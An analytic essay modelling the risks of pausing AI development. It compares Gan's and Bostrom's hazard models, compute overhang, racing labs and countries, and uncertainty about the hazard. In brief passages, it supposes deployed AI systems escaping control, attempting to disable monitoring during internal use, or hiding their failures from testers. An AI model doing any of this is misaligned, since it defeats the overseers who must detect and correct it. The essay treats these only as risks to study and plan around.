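As explained earlier, either no pause or the longest one allowed is at least as good as any length in between. Gan proves that this holds for any starting date, even if some knowledge fades later. If it does fade, the case for continuing the pause gets stronger as the pause goes on. New knowledge gives full protection to the model already in use but only partial protection to later ones, so the hazard during the pause falls faster than the hazard after it. A short pause might raise the total risk while a longer one lowers it.

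The result depends on assuming that researchers learn at a constant rate throughout the pause. If they used up the best ideas first, m would fall, and the pause should end when m reached its break-even value, w/R, assuming all the knowledge still carries over. Research would have to lose about 98 percent of its initial productivity to make further waiting not worthwhile in a pause at month 0, but only about 43 percent in one at month 15. Diminishing returns would therefore do little to limit an early pause but could make a late one quite short.

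### Bostrom's safety windfall

Diminishing returns are central to the more elaborate model in Bostrom's paper. It splits the time before launch into two stages, before and after AGI (artificial general intelligence) becomes technically deployable. In the first stage, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. In the second, they can run the real system in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their research. Bostrom expects the second stage to begin with a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then slow as the easier problems run out.

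Bostrom works through eight scenarios. This is one of them, with the total reduction over each stage calculated from its yearly rate:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Total fall over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5 percent | 23 percent |
| First months with AGI | 3.6 months | 70 percent | 30 percent |
| The following year | 1 year | 25 percent | 25 percent |
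| The next few years | 5 years | 5 percent | 23 percent |
| Afterwards | Unlimited | 2 percent | – |

The two fast stages together cut the launch risk by about 48 percent in 16 months. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, and that five years of ordinary research lowers this to 39 percent by the time AGI arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. If launching today carried a 20 percent risk, the best pause would be 9.4 months, and if it carried a 1 percent risk, it would be best not to pause.

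Across the eight scenarios, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom's assumed rate of progress drops. These lengths therefore come largely from the schedule he chose. He gives reasons for its general shape but has no measurements to support the rates.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the five-year stage before AGI. With a 50 percent initial risk, the best plan in this scenario is to skip that stage entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

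This plan raises the risk at launch from about 20 to 26 percent because it gives up five years of research. The extra risk is worth taking in Bostrom's model because, like his single-launch model, it includes ordinary deaths during the wait. This version also discounts future years and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. If the background hazard were Binder's 0.1 percent a year, someone minimizing the eventual risk would keep those five years of research and pause for much longer, about 66 years with the same schedule of safety progress.

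Bostrom's pause comes after AGI because of the windfall, and it is short largely because of ordinary deaths and discounting. If AI-designed weapons or other dangers doubled the death rate once AGI was near, the best pause for a 20 percent initial risk would shrink from 9.4 to 3.6 months. If a medical breakthrough instead lowered the death rate before launch to the level expected afterward, the best pause for a 50 percent initial risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

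### Where the learning happens

In Gan's basic scenario, researchers learn quickly from the start, at a rate that removes 64 percent of later hazard in a year. Bostrom assumes 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI and 70 percent a year in the first months after it. Safety research in Gan's scenario is therefore almost as productive at month 0 as Bostrom expects it to be once AGI exists.

The two starting points differ, however. Gan's month 0 requires an AI that fully automates software engineering, and in Bostrom's terms it could fall near the end of the stage before AGI. Gan's preference for pausing at month 0 is therefore compatible with moving quickly until then, and it doesn't imply that pausing in 2026 would be better.

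Bostrom's and Gan's models also differ on how dangerous it is to pause late. In Bostrom's model, launch risk arises only when someone deploys the system, so a finished AGI kept in a laboratory adds no danger unless he separately raises the death rate. In Gan's model, the system already in use can escape control during the pause. The hazard rate at month 17 is 0.183 per month, which would mean about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

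Putting Bostrom's learning rates into Gan's hazard curve shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose that at month 0 researchers reduce later hazard at a rate of only 5 percent a year, and that the windfall begins at month 15.

| Pause | Assumed learning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75 percent |
| One year from month 0 | 5 percent a year | 74 percent |
| 3.6 months from month 15 | 70 percent a year | 71 percent |
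| 1.3 years from month 15 | 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year | 76 percent |

With a windfall this large, a short late pause does better than a year-long pause at the start. But extending the late pause to 1.3 years makes it worse than no pause, because the slower learning in the second part of the pause no longer offsets the danger of the model in use. This example combines two sets of judgments and is not a forecast, but it shows that a brief, late pause can make sense for someone who cares only about eventual risk, if stopping at that stage is dangerous and research soon slows down.

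Better evidence on three quantities would help decide between the two:

- The productivity of safety research at different levels of capability. Researchers could compare how far the same amount of work reduces serious failures in successive generations of models. Amodei's contrast between the models of 2023 and those of 2026 suggests that productivity has already risen, but not whether another jump will come with AGI.
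- How well knowledge carries over. Researchers could apply safety methods developed on older models to newer ones, without adapting them, and measure how much protection remains.
- The danger of a model that developers hold back. Attempts to escape or to disable monitoring during internal use would be some evidence that a late pause is riskier than Bostrom's basic model assumes.

Such tests would measure failures researchers can observe, but a model capable of taking control might hide the most important ones. A good record during internal testing would therefore support a late pause less strongly than a bad record would count against it.

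### Whether developers could stop in time

Both models assume that a pause begins on the chosen date. Grace (2026), in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, objects that nobody can stop AI development at the precise moment they decide that stopping is important. A pause takes time to put into effect, and development continues meanwhile. In Gan's scenario, if governments ordered a year-long pause at month 12 but it took effect only at month 17, the risk would be 90 percent instead of 52 percent.

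Commenters on Grace's post disagree about how long it would take to put a pause in place. One expects governments to schedule the pause to begin two years after a successful negotiation, a delay longer than Gan's whole takeoff. Another thinks the US government could stop the main domestic companies quickly and settle the details afterwards, but that an arrangement with China would take longer.

An early pause could also affect the chance of a later one. Grace argues that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because the first pause would create the necessary machinery and show people that pausing is possible. Bostrom worries that people would see a premature pause as pointless and be less willing to stop when it mattered. One commenter on Grace's post points to the pandemic, after which many people judged the restrictions more harshly than they had at the time. Another thinks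 there is about an even chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

Grace's point about practice is persuasive for technical obstacles, since inspectors who have already monitored data centers would probably do it better the second time. It is less persuasive when the obstacle is political support, because a costly pause with no visible benefit could erode that support. Governments could avoid some of this tradeoff by developing ways to track chips and verify a halt before they decide when to pause. Even a government that preferred Bostrom's timing would need those tools ready before AGI arrived, because his most productive stage of research lasts less than four months.

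## How faster development after a pause changes the risk

Most of the comparisons so far assume that development resumes at its old speed after a pause. But chip factories and data centers might keep expanding while AI developers wait. The developers would then have more computing power than when they stopped, a surplus called a compute overhang, and could advance faster than before.

In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much compute, so at first it moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level. It gradually catches up with its old schedule. The takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months.

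### What doubling the speed does

As explained earlier, crossing a range of capability twice as fast halves the state hazard from that range. The effect on step hazard depends on the exponent ζ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With ζ included, the hazard rate is

λ = u(F) + v(F) × (dF/dt)^ζ

Doubling the speed multiplies the step hazard per month by 2^ζ and halves the number of months needed to cross the range. The total step hazard from the crossing is therefore multiplied by 2^ζ × ½, or 2^(ζ−1).

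| ζ | Step hazard per month at double speed | Total step hazard from the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

ζ would be above 1 if developers usually found a model's flaws only after several months of use. At double speed, they would train more of its successors before learning what was wrong with it. ζ could be below 1 if one safeguard covered many experiments at once.

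Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can raise the threshold above 1. Faster progress makes each month more dangerous, which gives society a reason to sacrifice more consumption for safety. Once society has begun making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard if

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

As before, β measures how strongly a cut in consumption reduces the hazard, and γ is the curvature of the utility function. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5.

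They warn that this model overstates the effect, because it assumes that a single sacrifice protects against every experiment underway. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. The threshold is still 1 before society starts making sacrifices, and their simulation places the present in that stage. Policy also seems unlikely to be ideal during a rush to use stockpiled chips after a pause.

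### Jones's Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2010) asked what a society should do if nearly all new ideas are beneficial but each has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. He compared continuing to make discoveries to playing Russian roulette. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, this is the case where ζ = 1 and there is no state hazard.

Suppose ten advances lie ahead, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 90.4 percent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. A pause after the fifth advance doesn't change this. Stopping for good after the fifth raises the chance of survival to 95.1 percent, because the last five advances never happen.

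In Jones's simple model, society should eventually stop growing if γ is 1 or more, because people eventually gain so little from extra consumption that they prefer safety. If γ is below 1, growth continues until a catastrophe happens. In his more detailed model, where researchers can also work on life-saving technologies, concern for safety slows growth without ending it.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies the idea to AI. Houlden's EA Forum summary, also called *The AI Dilemma* (2024), explains the basic version, in which an AI system speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. At 1 percent a year, running the system for twenty years gives a total risk of 18 percent, even if the twenty years start five years later. Switching it off after ten years lowers the total to 9.5 percent. Houlden then adds a pause to the model, which can reduce the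 total risk only because Houlden assumes that the system's yearly risk falls during the wait.

A permanent stop is safe in these models because they have no state hazard. In Gan's scenario, the AI model in use at the start carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month. If development stopped there permanently and nobody made that AI model safer, it would take about 49 years for the cumulative hazard to pass 1.386, the total under full-speed development.

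### The safest speed

With both kinds of hazard present, there can be a speed that minimizes the total. Write g for the speed, dF/dt. Each unit of capability takes 1/g months to cross, so it contributes a cumulative hazard of

u/g + v × g^(ζ−1)

The first term grows without limit as g approaches zero, so the safest speed is above zero if there is any state hazard. If ζ is 1 or less, the second term never rises with speed, so moving faster always lowers the total.

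If ζ is above 1, the second term eventually outweighs the first, and the safest speed is finite. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = (ζ − 1) × v × g^ζ

At the safest speed, the state hazard per month is ζ − 1 times the step hazard per month.

This explains Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that the risk-minimizing growth rate is positive but can be finite, which 2PM quotes from the latest version of their paper.

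Whether AI is already advancing too fast depends on ζ and on how much of the danger is state hazard and how much is step hazard. Gan assumes that the two are equal at every point on the full-speed path. In that case, if safety research has no effect, the safest speed is full speed when ζ is 2, 59 percent faster than full speed when ζ is 1.5, and 21 percent slower when ζ is 3.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

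Gan calculates the exact effect of a pause if safety research were useless, ζ were 1 and compute kept growing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, as before. Development then passes through every later level faster, which reduces the remaining state hazard of 0.693 by 0.201. Step hazard is unchanged, so the cumulative hazard falls by a net 0.173, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 70.3 percent.

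The whole benefit of the pause comes from moving faster afterwards. The lab spends an extra year with its least dangerous model and less time with each of the more dangerous ones. If every model had the same state hazard, the pause would raise the risk, because the takeoff would still end 5.2 months later than without the pause.

A later pause reduces the state hazard that follows by about as much as an earlier one, but the pause itself is more dangerous because the model in use is stronger. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts any later raises the risk. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and the break-even start moves to month 30.

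A steady slowdown has the opposite effect. One of Gan's rules reduces capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones.

### When faster steps are more dangerous

Gan notes that the pause could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. The table shows the scenario recalculated for different values of ζ, with the hazard of the full-speed path the same in each case. Both pauses begin at month 0, safety research has no effect, and the lab returns to using half of its compute for capability research. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

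| ζ | Risk with a one-year pause | Risk with a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.8 percent | 46.2 percent |
| 1 | 70.3 percent | 61.7 percent |
| 1.5 | 73.9 percent | 80.4 percent |
| 2 | 77.7 percent | 94.9 percent |

The one-year pause raises the risk if ζ is above about 1.6, and the three-year pause raises it if ζ is above about 1.4. Three years of growth would give the lab 64 times as much compute, enough to finish the takeoff in 3.6 months. In the model, a takeoff that fast is much safer than an 18-month one if ζ = 1. Readers who find this implausible probably doubt that ζ is 1.

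Fast development also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that research is as productive as in Gan's main calibration, and that the compute freed by the pause goes to safety. A year-long pause at the start then leaves a 15 percent risk if development resumes at its old pace. If the lab instead returns to its usual share of the larger compute supply, the risk is 20 percent even if the pause starts at the best time, month 1.5, because the dangerous models arrive after fewer months of research. The risk is higher even though ζ is 1 and faster crossing lowers the state hazard.

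### The compute-overhang objection

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. In one, hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. The world would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker AI systems and adapt to them. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, making the technology impossible to govern. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

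The claim about explosive advances is stronger for long pauses than for short ones, as the table suggests. It also holds only if ζ is well above 1 or safety research depends heavily on having time between models. Both conditions seem plausible for AI. Developers who find flaws by studying deployed models have less time to do so when the gap between models is shorter.

People could avoid some of the loss of experience with weaker systems by continuing to use existing models during the pause and learning from them, but they would still have little time with the intermediate models that came afterwards. The danger from consumer hardware, by contrast, doesn't depend on how development resumes. It limits how long a pause can safely last, and is a much stronger argument against a pause of decades than against one of a year.

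### Limiting chips

One proposed response is to prevent the overhang from forming. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want it to cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI. If only chip production were limited, algorithms could still improve, so developers could progress faster on the same hardware after the pause.

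If both compute and algorithms stood still during a pause, development would resume at its old speed. If safety research did nothing to reduce the risk, a one-year pause would then raise it to 75.7 percent whatever the value of ζ, because the pause would only add the 0.028 of cumulative hazard from waiting. With an overhang, the risk would be 77.7 percent when ζ is 2 and 70.3 percent when ζ is 1. Chip limits therefore remove both the possible harm and the possible benefit of moving quickly through dangerous levels.

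Chip limits would also reduce the compute available for customers and safety research. Gan's model can't show how large the overhang would be in practice, because it assumes compute grows at the same rate under every policy. A pause might discourage investment in new data centers if companies couldn't use them for training. Companies that expected the pause to end soon might instead build more, to be ready for the restart.

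### Resuming gradually

Developers could also keep the extra chips but use only some of them for capability research. In Gan's scenario, a lab that has paused for a year can follow its old development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, which frees compute for other work. Suppose the lab uses all its compute for safety research during the pause. If safety research then returns to its usual 5 percent of compute, the final risk is 9 percent. If it instead gets all the compute that capability research doesn't need, the final risk is 2 percent.

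That second plan leaves nothing for customers until month 30. A cheaper one starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. It leaves an 8 percent risk and costs customers about 4 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. (All of these risks depend on the fitted learning rate.)

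Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause followed by a return to the old pace raises the risk by at most 0.7 percentage points. Restarting at full speed is less risky than returning to the old pace if ζ is below about 1.7, and riskier if ζ is above that. After a one-year pause, returning to the old pace gives a risk 5.4 points higher than a full-speed restart if ζ is 1, but only 2 points lower if ζ is 2, so not knowing ζ is a weak reason to choose it. After a three-year pause, it gives a risk about 15 points higher if ζ is 1 and about 18 points lower if ζ is 2. The case for a slower restart is stronger if research works, because a slower restart also gives researchers more time.

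In principle, gradual resumption is better than limiting chip production, because it produces the same pace of development and leaves more compute for other uses. But it requires the rules to keep working after the pause ends, and it fails if rivals use their own accumulated compute at full speed. Limiting production would leave developers with fewer stockpiled chips to use immediately if an agreement collapsed. The choice therefore depends largely on how likely the rules are to survive the end of the pause.

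## What happens to the total risk when rivals keep going

A slower restart fails if rivals return to full speed, and a pause has the same weakness if they never stop. With several developers, a catastrophe at any one of them counts, so their hazard rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

A pause by one developer lowers only that developer's contribution to the total hazard, unless it also changes what the others do. Suppose three equally dangerous labs share the cumulative hazard of 1.386 in Gan's single-developer scenario, or 0.462 each. If all three pause for a year and continue their usual safety research, the total hazard falls to 0.511 and the risk falls from 75 to 40 percent, as before. If only one pauses, its hazard falls to 0.170 while the other two still contribute 0.924. The total is then 1.094, so the risk falls only to about 67 percent.

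That assumes the pause doesn't change how the other labs behave. If it made them about 32 percent more dangerous, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit.

### How a leader's pause changes the race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the single-developer scenario. The follower starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. It advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The lag and the catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project.

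Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Write G for the capability gap, a for the speed of the follower's own research and κ for the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + κG. If a is constant, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + κG/a) / κ

months. Doubling the original lead in this way requires copying to provide about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81 percent.

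A pause by the leader at the start of the takeoff changes the later hazard because it lets the follower close the gap, which takes 12 months. The follower adds no danger during that time, because Gan counts its hazard only once it reaches the leader's starting level. When the leader resumes, the two are level, and the leader can't pause again without falling behind.

If the leader pauses for more than a year, the less careful developer takes the lead. By then, a model of the same capability would be about 5.5 times as dangerous in the follower's hands as in the leader's, assuming Gan's learning rates, equal safety knowledge at the start, and a leader that spent the compute freed by the pause on safety. The pauses of 19 and 47 months that would bring risk down to 5 percent for a developer with no rivals are therefore too long for a leader that pauses alone.

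The 12 months of room depend on the follower being close in capability but far behind in compute. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, describes the real situation similarly in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, while Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. A follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

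A leader's pause can also slow the follower. The AI Futures Project points out that weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to imitate or steal. Better security strengthens this effect. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

If both countries develop at full speed, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers it to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer without the leader losing its position. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent and a 36-month one to 2.3 percent, if both countries comply throughout.

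All these figures assume that danger ends everywhere once either country has an AI that surpasses top human experts, perhaps because the winner uses it to stop the other's program safely. Gan also calculates the risk if each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself. The risk is then 99 percent with full-speed development, 94 percent with the leader's pause and 79 percent with the 24-month mutual pause. Most of the apparent benefit of a pause disappears because the follower still has to go through its own dangerous takeoff.

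In that second version, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does. It would be 47 percent if the follower kept researching safety at its slower pace but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses to do safety research therefore has a strong reason to share the results, even with a rival.

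The risk also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Assuming the first arrival ends the danger, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a 2.3 percent risk if the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 10.3 percent risk if it lasts 36.

### Domestic limits that raise global risk

Some rules lower the leader's risk but raise the global risk. Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly hazard and a rule that lets the leader use only older models for AI research. If we ignore the follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68 percent. The table shows the results when the follower keeps racing. The middle columns split the global risk according to the country where the catastrophe starts, so they add up to the total, apart from rounding.

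| Leader's policy | Global risk | Starts with the leader | Starts with the follower | Global risk if each country must finish its own takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 percent | 67 | 13 | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause for safety research | 29 percent | 19 | 10 | 94 percent |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 97 percent | 49 | 47 | 99 percent |
| Older models only for AI research | 87 percent | 51 | 36 | 97 percent |
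| 5 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41 percent | 11 | 31 | 86 percent |

The cap and the older-model rule slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to reach similar capability with less safety knowledge. The cap lowers the leader's cumulative hazard by about 0.34 and raises the follower's by more than 2. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly, so the follower spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

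This reversal depends on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. Under the other assumption, shown in the last column, neither rule raises the global risk above its full-speed level, but neither lowers it much.

In Gan's model, the follower also keeps to a fixed program, whatever the leader does. A real rival might respond to a pause by slowing down, or by cutting safety work to take advantage of it.

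### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to sustain

Compute keeps growing during a mutual pause, so the later a follower secretly resumed development, the less time it would need to reach the leader's frozen capability. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have less time to catch it, so deterring it would take more monitoring. In Gan's main example of a planned 36-month pause, after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for cheating to succeed. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

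The month-18.9 result depends on the assumed payoffs but not on the safety gap. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and control over AI at 4, and acknowledges that both numbers were chosen without evidence. The example also assumes a 10 percent risk if both countries cooperate and a 40 percent risk if they race. With the risks from Gan's simulation, 2.3 and 80 percent, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter the follower.

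Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final capability level first. If finishing first is what counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

### Racing under a shared hazard

Companies within one country face a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. A lab that slows down protects the value of all three but considers only the benefit to itself, and it gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

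A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if delaying all three labs by a month would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience for the payoff, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. Under a shared rule that maximized their joint value, the labs would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. This would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lower the risk from 75 to 6 percent.

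If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

Gan assumed the strength of the contest, choosing it so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, as in the full-speed scenario. The model therefore shows how strong commercial competition would have to be to make labs race this fast, but not whether it is that strong. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still helps, lowering the risk to 3.8 percent, but labs' disregard for the danger to other labs then explains more of the difference than the contest does.

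*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. The hazard is zero unless capability exceeds the level that current safety measures can handle, and it rises the further capability goes beyond that level. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

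The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either one would gain by racing. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

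In one intermediate example, the leader slows to a safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a temporary period of safety, so it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

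These conclusions depend on the assumed profits as well as the hazard. A firm that gains more from its own progress will stop racing only at a higher hazard. The safety gap in Gan's two-country model plays no part here, because both firms share the same level of safety and only the more capable firm creates danger. A leader's pause therefore stops the hazard from growing until the rival overtakes it. When hazards add across developers, the rival's models are dangerous even while it is behind. Adding hazards seems more realistic if a model can escape human control without being the strongest in the world.

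### How a pause can backfire

Besides compute overhang, a premature pause and longer exposure to existing dangers, Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They affect different parts of the hazard calculation:

- **Development moves to more dangerous places.** Work could continue underground, in less cooperative states or among less scrupulous developers. Countries that signed an agreement could run covert programs. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military, with less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. These would raise the remaining hazard.
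- **Other dangers grow.** Calls for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. Accusations of cheating could lead to conflict, and so could a recession that made people see the world as a fight over limited resources. The machinery for enforcing a pause could also make governments more totalitarian.
- **Safety work suffers.** Badly designed rules could replace real risk reduction with paperwork. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. Extremism and political polarization could make careful policy impossible, while AI companies could close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
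- **The pause never ends.** A temporary ban could become permanent, with the endless exposure described earlier, and humanity would never receive the benefits of superintelligence.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, so we can't tell from the list whether a particular pause would raise the total risk. Several of them could happen even if no pause began. He also notes that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

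Bostrom argues that a leader avoids many of these problems by voluntarily using up some of its lead, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level, both might still suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

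In Gan's model, such an agreement between equals is possible only if a secret program would need a long head start to win. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement could last until month 12.4 if the secret program needed a 12-month lead, but it could not begin if a six-month lead were enough.

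## How uncertainty about the hazard changes the answer

Each calculation so far has used one hazard curve, as if its height were known. But nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, how quickly safety research reduces the danger, or how a rival would respond to a pause. Someone deciding whether to pause therefore has to average over many possible worlds, each with its own hazard curve.

### Averaging over possible worlds

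Suppose half of the possible worlds have a cumulative hazard of 0.1 and half have a cumulative hazard of 2. The chance of survival is 90.5 percent in the safer worlds and 13.5 percent in the dangerous ones. The average is 52 percent, so the eventual risk is 48 percent.

Averaging the hazards first overstates the risk, because extra hazard raises the risk less when the hazard is already high. The average cumulative hazard is 1.05, which would suggest a risk of 65 percent.

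The effect of a pause depends on which worlds it makes safer:

| Effect of the pause | H in safer worlds | H in dangerous worlds | Average H | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.1 | 2 | 1.05 | 48.0 percent |
| Halves H in the safer worlds only | 0.05 | 2 | 1.025 | 45.7 percent |
| Halves H in the dangerous worlds only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 36.4 percent |
| Adds 0.1 in the safer worlds, removes 0.3 in the dangerous ones | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 49.9 percent |

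The pause in the last row lowers the average cumulative hazard but raises the probability of catastrophe. For any single hazard curve, a pause lowers that probability if it reduces the area under the curve. This rule doesn't hold for an average of several curves, so a government that averaged its experts' curves before testing a pause could misjudge whether the pause raises or lowers the risk.

Halving the hazard helps most when H is ln 4, or 1.386, because the risk then falls from 75 to 50 percent. This is also the full-speed hazard in Gan's scenario. Halving achieves little in much more dangerous worlds. If H is 6, it raises the chance of survival from 0.2 to 5 percent, about the same gain in percentage points as when H is 0.1.

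The 75 percent in that scenario might be an average. Suppose the risk is 99 percent in half of the possible worlds and 51 percent in the other half. The year-long pause lowers a 75 percent risk to 40 percent by cutting cumulative hazard by 63 percent. The same proportional cut in both kinds of world would leave an average risk of 52 percent. In general, a proportional cut in hazard lowers the average risk less when the danger varies between worlds than when every world has the average risk.

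*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban does so, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Safety research during a pause would matter mainly for the last two. If scientific barriers would have stopped AI anyway, the research would have little danger to remove.

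A pause can also be worth the risk when it probably won't work. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause lowers the risk by 35 points if safety research is as productive as assumed. It raises the risk by 0.7 points if research achieves nothing and computing power stays fixed. If those were the only two possibilities, the pause would lower the average risk as long as research had at least a 2 percent chance of working. If failure instead raised the risk by 10 points, perhaps because a less careful rival took the lead, research would need a 22 percent chance of working.

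### Why the observed hazard can fall without anything getting safer

Suppose that half of a large group of worlds have a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, and the other half have a constant rate of 0.1. At first, the average rate is 0.055. After 30 years, 74 percent of the safer worlds survive but only 5 percent of the dangerous ones do, so the average rate among the survivors is about 0.016, even though each world's own rate has stayed the same.

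Survival analysts use the term "frailty" for such hidden differences in danger. The term comes from studies of human mortality, in which frail people tend to die first, leaving a hardier group.

*Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) illustrates the same effect with a continuous range of constant hazard rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01 a year, the average chance of surviving t years is 1 / (1 + 0.01t). This is 10 percent after 900 years, compared with about 0.01 percent if every world had a rate of exactly 0.01. By then, the hazard rate observed among the surviving worlds is only 0.001 a year. But every world still has a constant hazard above zero, so each will eventually have a catastrophe.

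A commenter on Ismam's *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* points out that Toby Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the rate, so treating them as known rates exaggerates how quickly risk builds up if no catastrophe happens. Thorstad also assumes a known rate in calculating that a risk of 20 percent a century leaves about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries. If the rate were equally likely to be 40 percent a century or zero, the risk in the first century would still be 20 percent, but the chance of surviving all fifty would be about 50 percent.

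Researchers face the same problem when they study AI agents. Agents complete a smaller share of longer tasks, and some analysts have read the shape of this decline as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

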